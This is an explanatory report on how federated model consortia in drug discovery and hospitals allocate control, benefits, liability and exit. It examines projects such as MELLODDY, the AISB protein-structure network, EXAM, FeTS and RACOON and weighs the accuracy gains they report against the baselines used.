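# Governance Lessons from Federated Model Consortia in Drug Discovery, Hospitals and Banking

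## What is a federated model consortium, and what has to be governed?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on several parties' data without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends out only the resulting change to the model. A federated model consortium is a group of separate institutions that trains a model this way under agreed rules. Drug companies, hospitals and banks have formed such groups or tried to, some because their records are trade secrets, others because privacy law restricts moving them.

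Institutions federate because one institution's data often makes a poor model. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gathered 8,149 head-to-head comparisons from 160 medical studies. Methods that leave data in place, including federated learning, beat models trained at a single institution in 83% of the comparisons on accuracy. Pooling all the data in one place beat these methods on accuracy 78% of the time, though the two approaches were about equal at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. But laws or contracts frequently rule out pooling, as *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) points out. The realistic alternative to federation is usually for each hospital to train alone.

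When each member of a consortium keeps its own data, the members must still decide who directs the training, who may use the resulting model, who pays when something goes wrong, and on what terms a member may leave. Governments, universities or companies that wanted to build one large AI model together would have to answer the same questions.

### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" at Google, along with a training procedure that many later systems still use. Training proceeds in rounds, and a round goes like this:

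1. The orchestrator, the party that runs the training, sends the current model to the members taking part.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records. It works through them in small batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what the model outputs) in whatever direction reduces the error.
3. Each member returns an update: the difference between the model it received and the model it now has.
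4. The orchestrator averages the updates and adds the average to the old model. This gives the new global model, from which the next round starts.

Every member has to begin each round from an identical copy of the model, as step 1 requires, and somebody has to make sure of it. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of a common starting point by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaging their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it made fewer errors on the full data set than either network alone.

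In a test of FLIP, a platform for hospitals, Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran 50 rounds of federated training between a site in Britain and one in Thailand. After a slow first round, each later round took a little over 12 minutes. The Thai computer needed nearly all of that time and the British one about two minutes, so the British site spent most of each round waiting. The averaging took a fifth of a second.

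McMahan and colleagues average in proportion to data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from member $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records that member $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ members. Each member's update is weighted by its share of the total records.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 records. Training at hospital A raises one model parameter by 0.8, training at B raises it by 0.2, and training at C lowers it by 0.1.

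| Hospital | Records | Update | Share by data | Effect | Equal share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +0.8 | 0.1 | +0.08 | 1/3 | +0.267 |
| B | 300 | +0.2 | 0.3 | +0.06 | 1/3 | +0.067 |
| C | 600 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.06 | 1/3 | −0.033 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | **+0.08** | | **+0.30** |

With the same hospitals and records, the parameter moves almost four times as far under equal shares as it does under weighting by data. Neither rule is neutral, because weighting by data gives C more say than A and B combined, while equal shares make one patient at A count as much as six at C. Members also report their own record counts, and in the plain version of the scheme nobody else can see the data to check them.

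So somebody has to choose the rule. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a review of federated learning in health care, uses a general weight for each member in the formula, where McMahan and colleagues use the member's share of records. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) does the same in its account of MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained models together.

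The choice of averaging rule affects how well the model works, and for whom. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment on kidney cancer images in which researchers replaced the usual averaging, which favours institutions with a lot of data, with a rule that included a fairness term. Accuracy at the institution with the smallest data set rose from 75.3% to 83.5%. Average accuracy was also higher, at 86.7% against 82.1% for a standard method. A consortium can't count on that result, and if a rule that helps small members lowers accuracy for large ones, the members will have to negotiate which rule to use.

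### Phones and institutions

McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind. A keyboard app can get better at suggesting the next word by learning from what millions of people type, and there are good reasons not to copy all those messages to a data centre. Each round, the orchestrator picks a random fraction of the phones that are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and no single phone matters much. The company behind the app also runs the server, so it can set the rules by itself.

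Engineers call this cross-device federated learning. They use "cross-silo" for training among a small number of institutions that take part throughout, as in a consortium. Of the 107 health-care studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 98 were cross-silo and only seven cross-device. The arithmetic is much the same in both settings, but a hospital has its own lawyers, can refuse to join, and will ask what it gets in return.

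Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects. All of them described projects that rest on legal contracts covering the training procedure, the data each member must bring, access to the model, and penalties for breach. Each deployment had a single trusted coordinator. The study also compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers in the field. Those papers concentrate on technical problems such as the burden of sending updates back and forth, which few interviewees regarded as a major difficulty. Interviewees said projects were held up by legal review, problems of trust between members, and managers who had never heard of the method. Only four of the 21 worked for institutions that own data, so the findings mostly reflect the views of platform builders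 and researchers.

The coordinator has real power, whether it is a member, a university or a hired firm. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, note that whoever runs the server controls how the updates combine, when members send them, and which security and privacy measures apply. These choices can change the model's accuracy and biases, even if the coordinator never sees a record. In some systems, members exchange updates directly without a central server, but 95 of the 107 studies in Li and colleagues' review used one.

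### What stays and what leaves

The claim that "the data never leaves" is true of the raw records but little else. In FLIP, images and individual patient records stay at the hospital, but the central hub receives model updates, counts of patients who match a query, performance scores for each round, and logs of what the software did.

The companies in MELLODDY shared less. They wanted to predict how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests, but the list of tests each company runs is secret. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore split the model in two. All ten companies trained the lower layers, the "common trunk", together. Each company trained its own output layers, the "private head", and never sent them anywhere. The companies also removed the names of tests and targets from the data before loading it onto the platform. At the end, each company had the same trunk with a different head,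 so the consortium had no single finished model to own.

Model updates can reveal information about the records behind them. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a basic language model has one parameter per word, so the parameters that change show exactly which words the user typed. The leak is less direct in larger models but still present, which is why MELLODDY used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the orchestrator see the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

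### Four things to allocate

A consortium has to divide up four things among its members.

- Control is the power to decide what the consortium trains, on whose data and under which averaging rule, and who may join.
- Benefits are the model itself, the right to use or sell it, and any money or scientific credit that comes from it.
- Liability is the duty to answer, and pay, when an update or the model leaks data or the model harms someone.
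- Exit is a member's right to leave, with terms on what it keeps, what it owes and what happens to its past contribution.

GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*, part of a government guide to federated learning, gives much the same list. Under this guidance, an agreement should cover how members join, are suspended and leave; who has access to the global model, the local models and the logs; intellectual property and publication rights; notification of breaches; and the deletion of intermediate files. It should also cover what to do about a member that takes the model but sends only stale or minimal updates. GovTech Singapore leaves the specific terms to the parties.

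The location of the data settles little about how a consortium should be governed. Suppose hospitals A, B and C, which hold 100, 300 and 600 records, together train a model to detect strokes on brain scans. The scans never leave their hospitals, and C runs the server.

After six months C wants to admit an insurance company as a fourth member, and A and B object. A and B can each stop training on their own scans. FLIP builds this control into the software, so no job runs at a site that has not approved the project. But withholding scans doesn't give A and B a vote on admitting the insurer, and C can carry on with the insurer, starting from a model that A and B helped to make.

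Then a software firm offers to buy the model. A supplied only a tenth of the scans, but they include nearly all the examples of one rare kind of stroke, so A wants more than a tenth of the price. A's scans are still in its basement, but that has no bearing on its share because the firm is buying only the model.

Next the model misses a stroke at B, and the patient's family sues. B suspects that A mislabelled some of its own scans, but only A can see them to check. Keeping the data local makes matters worse here because it hides the evidence from everyone except the party under suspicion.

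Finally, A leaves and asks the others to remove its contribution from the model. In the one-parameter example, A accounted for the entire first-round change of 0.08, because the updates from B and C, averaged by data, would have cancelled without it (1/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 0). Subtracting 0.08 would repair the first round but not the second, because B and C began the second round from a starting point that A had shifted, and their own updates include the effect of that shift. Deleting A's scans would not change the model. Retraining from scratch would remove A's influence, but it would mean repeating all the training. Some of the researchers and platform builders whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed wanted members to train separately and merge their models once, so that the others could later subtract a departing member's contribution.

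### How many have trained for real

Many papers on federated learning involve no consortium. They commonly split one data set into pieces and treat each piece as if it sat in a different hospital. In *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, Santos and Keane (2026) want researchers to declare which kind of study they have done, using a six-level scale based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Levels 1 and 2 are simulations, and separate institutions keep their own data and exchange updates only from level 3 upward. This distinction matters for governance because a simulation can't test an agreement between institutions. Real training across institutions usually needs such an agreement, even though the raw data stays where it is.

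In the newest count, Shi and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of cancer imaging published between January 2019 and August 2026. Six of them (8.8%) trained across real, separate sites. Thirty-four split data sets artificially and 32 simulated the sites with data from different places, and a few studies fell into more than one category. Li and colleagues, who covered all of health care up to May 2024, found 10 real deployments among 107 studies. An older figure that is still cited comes from *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which found real-life application in 5.2% of 612 articles, in a search that ended in August 2023.

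These numbers support little more than "fewer than one in ten." They are weak evidence of steady growth because the reviewers drew different samples, and one extra study among 68 moves the share by about 1.5 percentage points. The reviews cover only health-care papers, so they leave out banks, and they may miss companies that train models privately with partners and never publish a paper.

Even real deployments can look bigger than they are. Garcia-Dias and colleagues reviewed the main health-care platforms and separated the sites that had installed the software from those that had trained a model together. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its platform in all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used six of them and 582 lung scans. A blood-test consortium reported a result for 25 centres by dividing up the data from one trial, and its only live training run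 joined two institutions. FLIP's own demonstration used two sites and synthetic X-rays. The clear exception is FeTS, a brain-tumour project that trained a model across 71 sites on 6,314 cases.

Santos and Keane attribute the gap between simulation and real training largely to governance and networks rather than algorithms, which fits what Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews. Scholars have written little about governance. A scoping review that Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite found only seven papers that directly addressed governing federated learning in health care.

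## What have drug companies gained by training models together?

Drug companies have run some of the few federated projects that used rival firms' real data. MELLODDY, which brought together ten companies from 2019 to 2022, slightly improved every member's predictions. In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, five companies greatly improved the accuracy of a public model that predicts how drug molecules sit inside proteins. Nobody has yet shown that either project led to a better drug.

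### Ten companies, 40,000 tests

Early in a drug project, chemists need to know what a compound does, such as whether it blocks the target protein or damages the liver. Laboratories find out by running tests called assays. Making and testing compounds is expensive, so each company also trains models on decades of its own experiments to predict assay results from a compound's chemical structure. Patents don't yet cover most of the results of these experiments, so companies guard them as trade secrets, and Oldenhof and colleagues write that no company would give them to another.

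Some groups pool their data. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites ATOM, a consortium that combines databases from government, industry and universities. MELLODDY's ten companies were competitors and chose federation instead.

The project ran from June 2019 to May 2022. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that took part, counted 17 partners: the ten drug companies (including Amgen, Bayer, GSK, Janssen and Novartis) plus universities and technology firms. The budget was €18.4 million, according to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*. The drug companies contributed €10 million, an average of about €1 million each, NVIDIA added €120,000, and public grants covered the rest.

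For the main prediction tasks, the companies used about 100 million measurements, covering about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 assays. In a grid with a row for every compound and a column for every assay, about one cell in 8,000 would contain a measurement, and the model has to predict the rest. The companies also used about 2 billion measurements from quick screens, which test each compound at a single concentration. These helped train the models but did not count towards their scores.

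When two companies had tested compounds against the same protein, they had usually used different laboratory methods, so MELLODDY treated every assay as a separate task. As a result, the companies' tasks overlapped little, and each member could gain from the other nine only indirectly, through the shared lower layers, which were trained on more chemistry than any one company had seen.

The members trained once a year, on a larger scale each time. The third year's run took 219 separate training jobs and cost $1.189 million in cloud computing. The companies first trained on 60% of the data and used another 20% to choose the models' settings. They then retrained on that 80% and scored the models on the remaining 20%. Finally, they trained on all the data, which left none for scoring the final models, so Oldenhof and colleagues could only assume that these were better still.

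### What a 4% gain means

For all ten companies, the joint model beat the one the company could train on its own data alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models were typically 4% better at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating how strong a compound's effect was.

These percentages are shares of the distance between the company's own model and a perfect one:

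$$\text{gain} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}} - s_{\text{alone}}}{1 - s_{\text{alone}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{alone}}$ is the score of the company's own model, $s_{\text{joint}}$ is the score of the joint model, and 1 is a perfect score. For the sorting task, the score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of compounds marked active that really are active, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the model. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the companies' own models. A company that started at 0.70 had 0.30 left to gain, and 4% of that is 0.012, so its joint model would score 0.712. Roughly speaking, 70 of every 100 compounds its own model marked active would really be active, compared with 71 for the joint model.

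The score for estimating the strength of an effect was R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the model accounts for. The companies' own models scored 0.3 to 0.4. A 2% gain would raise a score of 0.35 to about 0.363.

The joint models also made confident predictions for a wider range of compounds. The researchers measured how often a model labelled a compound "active" or "inactive" rather than leaving it unclassified. Oldenhof and colleagues put the typical gain at 10%, while the 2026 review gives a median of 12%. This wider range may matter more to chemists than the extra point of accuracy, because they often work on compounds unlike any their company has made before.

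The gains were largest for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and gets rid of a compound) and toxicology, and were also larger for assays in which the companies were still collecting data. According to slides from MELLODDY, the average gain for pharmacokinetic assays was 1.63 points out of 100 on the precision-recall score, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A likely reason is that companies run similar tests in these areas. Every drug company wants to know whether the liver will break down a compound, whatever disease the compound is for, and companies often buy standard safety tests from the same kind of outside laboratory. A test against one company's secret target has no close equivalent at other companies.

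*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's scientific paper, reports that accuracy rose with the total volume of training data, "albeit with saturating return", meaning that additional data helped less and less. The published results don't identify companies by name, so outsiders can't check whether the companies with the least data gained the most.

### After the last run

In 2022 the partners planned to continue. The MELLODDY slides describe a plan to offer the platform as a paid service. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) reported plans to extend the technology to genomics, tissue images and biologics (large-molecule drugs such as antibodies). According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, there were talks about continuing, and new activity was expected to start in 2023. However, the ten companies don't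 appear to have trained models together again.

All ten companies reported benefits and planned to use the models in their own drug projects, and the partners published much of the code. Owkin, which coordinated the project and ran the central server, also gained. A presentation for Owkin (Galtier, 2022) listed the company's gains as proof that its technology worked, security audits, experience at scale, and a wider network of possible customers.

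At least five of MELLODY's ten drug companies have since joined other federated groups. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which owns Janssen, belong to AISB, and Boehringer Ingelheim was an early member. Amgen takes part in FAITE, a project on biologic drugs. Servier helped found a network that the Berlin company Apheris runs for predicting absorption and toxicity. MELLODY's gains were largest on the kind of assay this network covers. Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data* reports more than a million measurements from 710 assays, and 34 combinations of property and metric that have become accurate enough to use in projects. It doesn't report how many combinations fell short.

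### Five companies and one protein model

Apheris also runs AISB, which works on predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins. Many drugs act by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and seeing how a molecule sits there helps chemists decide which part of it to change. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 predict the shape of a protein together with the molecule bound to it, which researchers call co-folding. These models learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of those contain an approved or experimental drug.

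Drug companies have thousands of such structures in their own archives. According to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, John Karanicolas of AbbVie said the companies' internal data are exactly what the public archive lacks.

AISB's early members included AbbVie, Boehringer Ingelheim, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi. Only AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson had signed up for the first joint model when Apheris announced it in March 2025. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined them in October 2025 (Reuters, *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery*, 2025). The network now has nine members, and each chooses which projects to enter.

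The five companies started from OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold3 built by Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training, on a combined 20,167 structures from their own data. According to Apheris, this roughly tripled the number of drug-relevant structures available for training.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the five companies first agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, because each had prepared its structures under its own conventions. They also agreed on a way to choose test structures without seeing one another's data, to keep one company's test cases out of another's training set. The five then trained in step for about a month, each running 16 graphics processors inside its own systems. Apheris counts less than ten weeks from the first joint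 training run to the finished model, which excludes recruiting, security approvals and preparation. The last three companies joined more than six months after the announcement.

The test used 1,056 private structures that the companies had kept out of training. Apheris reports two results:

- The share of predictions that got the contact between drug and protein right to a high standard rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The pass mark was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares predicted and real distances between atoms.
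- The share that put the drug molecule in the right position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. A prediction passed if it lay within 2 ångströms of the real position, on average. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and atoms in a molecule are typically one or two ångströms apart.

With 1,056 test cases, luck in the choice of structures would move either figure by about three points, which is too little to explain rises of 16 and 18 points.

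The choice of baseline matters more. The lower figure in each pair is for OpenFold3 before fine-tuning, which did worse on these structures than the average public model (38.4% on contacts and 32.2% on position). The strongest public model came within 11 points of the joint model on contacts and within 10 or 11 on position, depending on which of Apheris's figures is used.

All of these numbers come from Apheris, which sells the platform, and are based on tests on structures that only the five companies hold. Ewen Callaway covered the work in a Nature news report on 14 September 2026, but no outside laboratory can rerun the tests without the structures.

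The public comparison also leaves out at least one serious private competitor. Scientific American reported that Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, has built its own system, IsoDDE. Isomorphic says IsoDDE predicts how tightly a molecule binds better than the public model Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods do. AlQuraishi was especially impressed by its results on molecules very unlike its training data, and took them as a sign that Isomorphic had found something new in its methods. Apheris's sales pitch is that data matter more than model design, but if AlQuraishi is right, a company with a better design might get similar gains without joining a consortium.

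AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now going further with AISB Bind, in which they are training one model to predict how strongly small molecules bind to their targets. They are combining structures with measurements of binding strength and results from mass screening. AISB Bind had published no accuracy results by late September 2026.

### When one company owns the starting model

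Eli Lilly set up TuneLab in 2025 on different terms. Lilly lets smaller companies use some of the models it had already trained on its own data. In return, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* explains, the users let Lilly train the models further on their data, which the users keep. *How Eli Lilly's new platform TuneLab codevelops AI models with biotech* (2025), a podcast interview with TuneLab's head, Aliza Apple, says the models are mainly used to predict how the body handles small molecules and whether an antibody will be practical to develop into a drug. Early users included the biotech companies Firefly Bio and Superluminal.

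A small biotech may have only a few hundred measurements of its own, so most of its benefit probably comes immediately, from using a model that Lilly built on decades of data. Any later gain from joint training would also benefit Lilly and the other users. Apple has called improving the models "the entire premise of the project", but there seem to be no public figures on how much the users' data have improved them. Without such figures, TuneLab is evidence that companies will let a good model train on their data in exchange for access to it, but not yet that the training improves the model.

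### Why the gains differed

The table compares MELLODDY and AISB using MELLODDY's measure, which is the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that the joint model closed. The MELLODDY rows use a typical starting score.

| Task | Compared with | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY: active or inactive | Company's own model | 0.70 | 0.712 | 4% |
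| MELLODDY: strength of effect | Company's own model | 0.35 | 0.363 | 2% |
| AISB: contact with protein | OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 52.1% | 26% |
| AISB: contact with protein | Strongest public model | about 41% | 52.1% | 19% |
| AISB: position of drug | OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 28.9% | 46.8% | 25% |
| AISB: position of drug | Strongest public model | 36–37% | 46.8% | 16–17% |

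Much of the difference comes from the baselines behind the "Before" column. MELLODDY compared joint training with training alone. Apheris's main figures compare a model trained on private structures with models that had never seen one, so they combine the gain a company would have got by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures with the gain it got from the other four companies. Only the second is a gain from federation. Apheris reports that the joint model beat every model fine-tuned on one company's data, but its summaries of the results don't give the margin, which is the number a company deciding whether to join would most want.

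There are also reasons to expect a real difference. AISB's members averaged about 4,000 structures each, and the public archive had few that involved drugs, so each new structure added a lot. MELLODDY's members averaged ten million measurements each, not counting the quick screens, and had already reached the point where extra data helped less.

The AISB companies also worked on the same task. A protein and a drug molecule fit together by the same physics in every laboratory, so what the model learns from a Takeda structure can be directly useful to AbbVie. In MELLODDY, by contrast, each company had its own assays. According to the 2026 review, federated learning gives access to more data but doesn't remove differences in terminology, test design or the kinds of compound that each institution holds.

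Some of the gap may come from AISB's scoring method. A predicted position that is off by 1.9 ångströms passes and one off by 2.1 fails, so a small improvement across many structures can turn many failures into passes. MELLODDY's precision-recall score has no single pass mark.

AISB Bind should help to separate these explanations. Like MELLODDY, it uses activity measurements and screening results, and two of its four members also took part in MELLODDY. But it adds structures and trains for one task that all four share. If its gain over each company's own model is large, the shared task and the structures are probably the reason. A gain of a few per cent would suggest that MELLODDY's gains were already close to the most this sort of data can give.

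### Better predictions and better drugs

Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how these models perform on real drug projects. Apheris notes that AlphaFold3 places more than 75% of drug-like molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions on PoseBusters, a standard public test, while the average public model did so for only 32.2% on the AISB companies' structures. If public tests can overstate accuracy that much, accuracy on private structures may also be a poor guide to success in patients.

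The models predict laboratory results, but a compound can bind its target well in a dish and still do nothing for the disease. Oldenhof and colleagues note that about 90% of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail. Better predictions could save time and money before trials by sparing chemists from making compounds that would never work, but they would not necessarily produce better medicines.

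It is also too early to count approved drugs. Hugo Ceulemans, MELLODDY's project leader, told NVIDIA that bringing a drug to market takes 13 years on average. On that timetable, a project that began with MELLODDY's final models in 2022 would finish around 2035.

Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* concluded in 2026 that the overall impact of AI in drug discovery "has remained muted", and blamed a shortage of reliable measurements of how drug molecules bind. Diamond, a British research facility, leads a project that produces such measurements, so it has an interest in that explanation. Its judgment about impact is harder to dismiss, because an organisation that promotes AI models for drug discovery had reason to report success.

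The companies' continued participation is some evidence that they find the models useful. Three of the five that fine-tuned OpenFold3 signed up for AISB Bind, and Johnson & Johnson has taken part in MELLODDY, the OpenFold3 project and AISB Bind. But MELLODDY cost a drug company only about €1 million on average over three years, well under a thousandth of the figure Ceulemans gave for the cost of one drug, so a company could sensibly join for a small chance of a small improvement. Helping rivals may be a bigger drawback than the expense, and BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026) calls it an open question how far companies will go in offering strategically valuable data on those terms.

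Evidence could come well before 2035. A company could use the joint model in some drug projects and its own model in similar ones, then compare how many compounds its chemists had to make before finding one worth testing further. The members have the records to do this, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

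## What have hospitals achieved, and what slowed them?

Hospital consortia have published larger gains than MELLODDY did, and several have compared the joint model with the model each hospital could train alone. The gains go mainly to hospitals with few patients or a poor model of their own. Setting up a consortium has usually taken far longer than training the model, and none of the main consortia appears to have put a model into routine care.

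### Two early studies

EXAM dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when emergency doctors had to judge which patients would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes how 20 institutions on four continents trained EXAM to help with that judgment. The model used a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to score how much help with breathing the patient would need 24 and 72 hours later, from 0 (none) to 1 (death).

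The institutions had 16,148 cases in total, or about 800 each. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs a treatment above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the 24-hour prediction, the institutions' own models averaged 0.795 on their own patients, and the joint model averaged 0.920. The institutions' own models averaged 0.667 on patients from all the institutions.

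By MELLODDY's measure, EXAM closed 61% of the gap between the local score and a perfect score, compared with about 4% for MELLODDY. The comparison is rough because the two projects scored their models differently, but a hospital with 800 patients has more to learn from others than a drug company with ten million measurements.

Dayan's team also tested the model at three Massachusetts hospitals that were not involved in training. At the largest, it identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88% of the rest. This test was fairly easy, since all three hospitals shared an ethics approval with five of the training hospitals and may have had similar patients and practices. The model also learned from the oxygen treatment patients received, and early in the pandemic many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution to patients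 who may not have needed it. NVIDIA organised the study and employed many of its authors, so it had an interest in a good result.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) was larger. Its model outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans, which helps doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy. Only about three people in 100,000 develop the disease each year, so no single hospital sees enough patients to train a reliable model. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,314 patients from 71 sites, but only 49 sites trained the model in the federation. Another 16 had supplied public scans of 231 patients, which the researchers used to build a starting model, and the other six kept their 590 cases for testing.

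The best-known result is a 33% improvement over the starting model in outlining the part of the tumour that a surgeon would aim to remove. The researchers measured this with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap with a doctor's outline) to 1 (identical). The starting model scored 0.62, so a 33% gain means roughly 0.82. At the six sites that had not trained the model, the gain was 27%. For the whole tumour, the reported gain is 23% in the paper's abstract and 16% in its results section.

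The baseline is a public model, as in Apheris's main figures for AISB, and not one a member could have trained for itself. Pati and colleagues compared the joint model with local training only once. The four largest contributors, each with more than 200 cases, separately continued training the starting model on their own data, and the researchers combined the four models' predictions. The joint model did better than this combination, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

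Doubling the size of the federation didn't clearly help either. A preliminary model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites did about as well as the final one in a test on 154 cases. Pati and colleagues note that the preliminary model already differed from the doctors' outlines by no more than doctors differ from one another, which left little room for improvement. They add that the four large centres had an advantage because they started from a public model trained on scans from 16 sites.

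### Which hospitals gain

The German radiology network RACOON allows a more direct comparison. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a model at six of the network's 38 university hospitals to outline three kinds of lung damage on CT scans. Each hospital's update counted equally in the averaging. The preprint, *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (2024), gives the Dice scores hospital by hospital:

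| Hospital | Its own model | Joint model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 0.08 | 0.39 | +0.31 |
| Kiel | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Munich (Technical University) | 0.44 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| Berlin (Charité) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Essen | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Frankfurt | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |

Almost all of the average gain comes from Cologne, whose own model barely worked. Without Cologne, the average moves only from 0.462 to 0.466.

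Bujotzek and colleagues conclude that federated learning beat the simpler alternatives in every setting they tried. With all six hospitals, that holds only for a blend of the joint model and each hospital's own model. The blend had the best average rank across four measures, at 2.29. The hospitals' own models averaged 3.17, slightly ahead of the plain joint model at 3.29. In separate runs with three hospitals each, the plain joint model ranked ahead of the hospitals' own models.

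The three-hospital runs also suggest that new members can make a model worse for existing ones. Radiologists in Munich, Essen and Frankfurt drew the outlines by hand, while the other three hospitals corrected outlines drawn by a computer. When the hand-drawing hospitals trained among themselves, the joint model averaged 0.46 on their patients, but this fell to 0.44 after the other three joined. The newcomers' own average rose from 0.44 to 0.46. These shifts are small, but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) also lists unexpectedly uneven accuracy as a risk of federated training.

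A study of Brazilian hospitals found similar results. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used the records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

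In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict deaths within a year of bowel cancer surgery. On Danish patients, the joint model scored 0.805 and the Danish model 0.806. On Norwegian patients, the joint model scored 0.791 and the Norwegian model 0.802. The joint model did no better than each country's own model on that country's patients, but it did better than the Norwegian model on Danish patients.

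The hospitals whose data a consortium most needs are often the ones that gain least in accuracy, so they need some other reason to join. Bujotzek and colleagues recommend offering scientific credit and visibility, including to the IT staff and radiologists who do the work. Rare diseases are another reason, since even a very large hospital may have too few cases of its own.

### The American cancer networks

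Rare cancers are part of the case for the Cancer AI Alliance, which four American cancer centres announced in October 2024: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) in New York, and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Fred Hutch coordinates the alliance, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. MSK puts the funding at $40 million. Seven technology partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, support the alliance.

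The alliance launched its platform on 1 October 2025, about a year after the announcement. Dana-Farber reports that the platform connects records on more than a million patients, with identifying details removed. It also withholds any answer that covers fewer than five patients.

Eight pilot projects are testing the system, two from each centre. In one of the Fred Hutch pilots, Clemens Grassberger is building a model to identify which patients with cancer that has spread to their bones would benefit most from early radiotherapy. Up to half of patients with advanced cancer develop these tumours, too many to treat them all in advance. Each centre will train the model on about 70% of its data and test it on the rest. A Johns Hopkins team is fine-tuning a language model on health records to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Projects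 at Johns Hopkins Utilize AI in Cancer Research* (2025).

By late 2026 the alliance appears to have published no accuracy figures for any of the eight pilots. It has shown one result from all four centres, a chart comparing how long lung cancer patients survived on two drugs. An AI tool from the Allen Institute for AI, one of the partners, produced the chart from a question in plain English, and the team presented it at the platform's launch at a conference in Seattle. Simone Dekker of Fred Hutch said the analysis would have taken several months by traditional methods. But a survival chart needs only counts of patients and deaths over time, so producing one tests the connections between the centres and the format of their data, but not whether joint training makes a better model.

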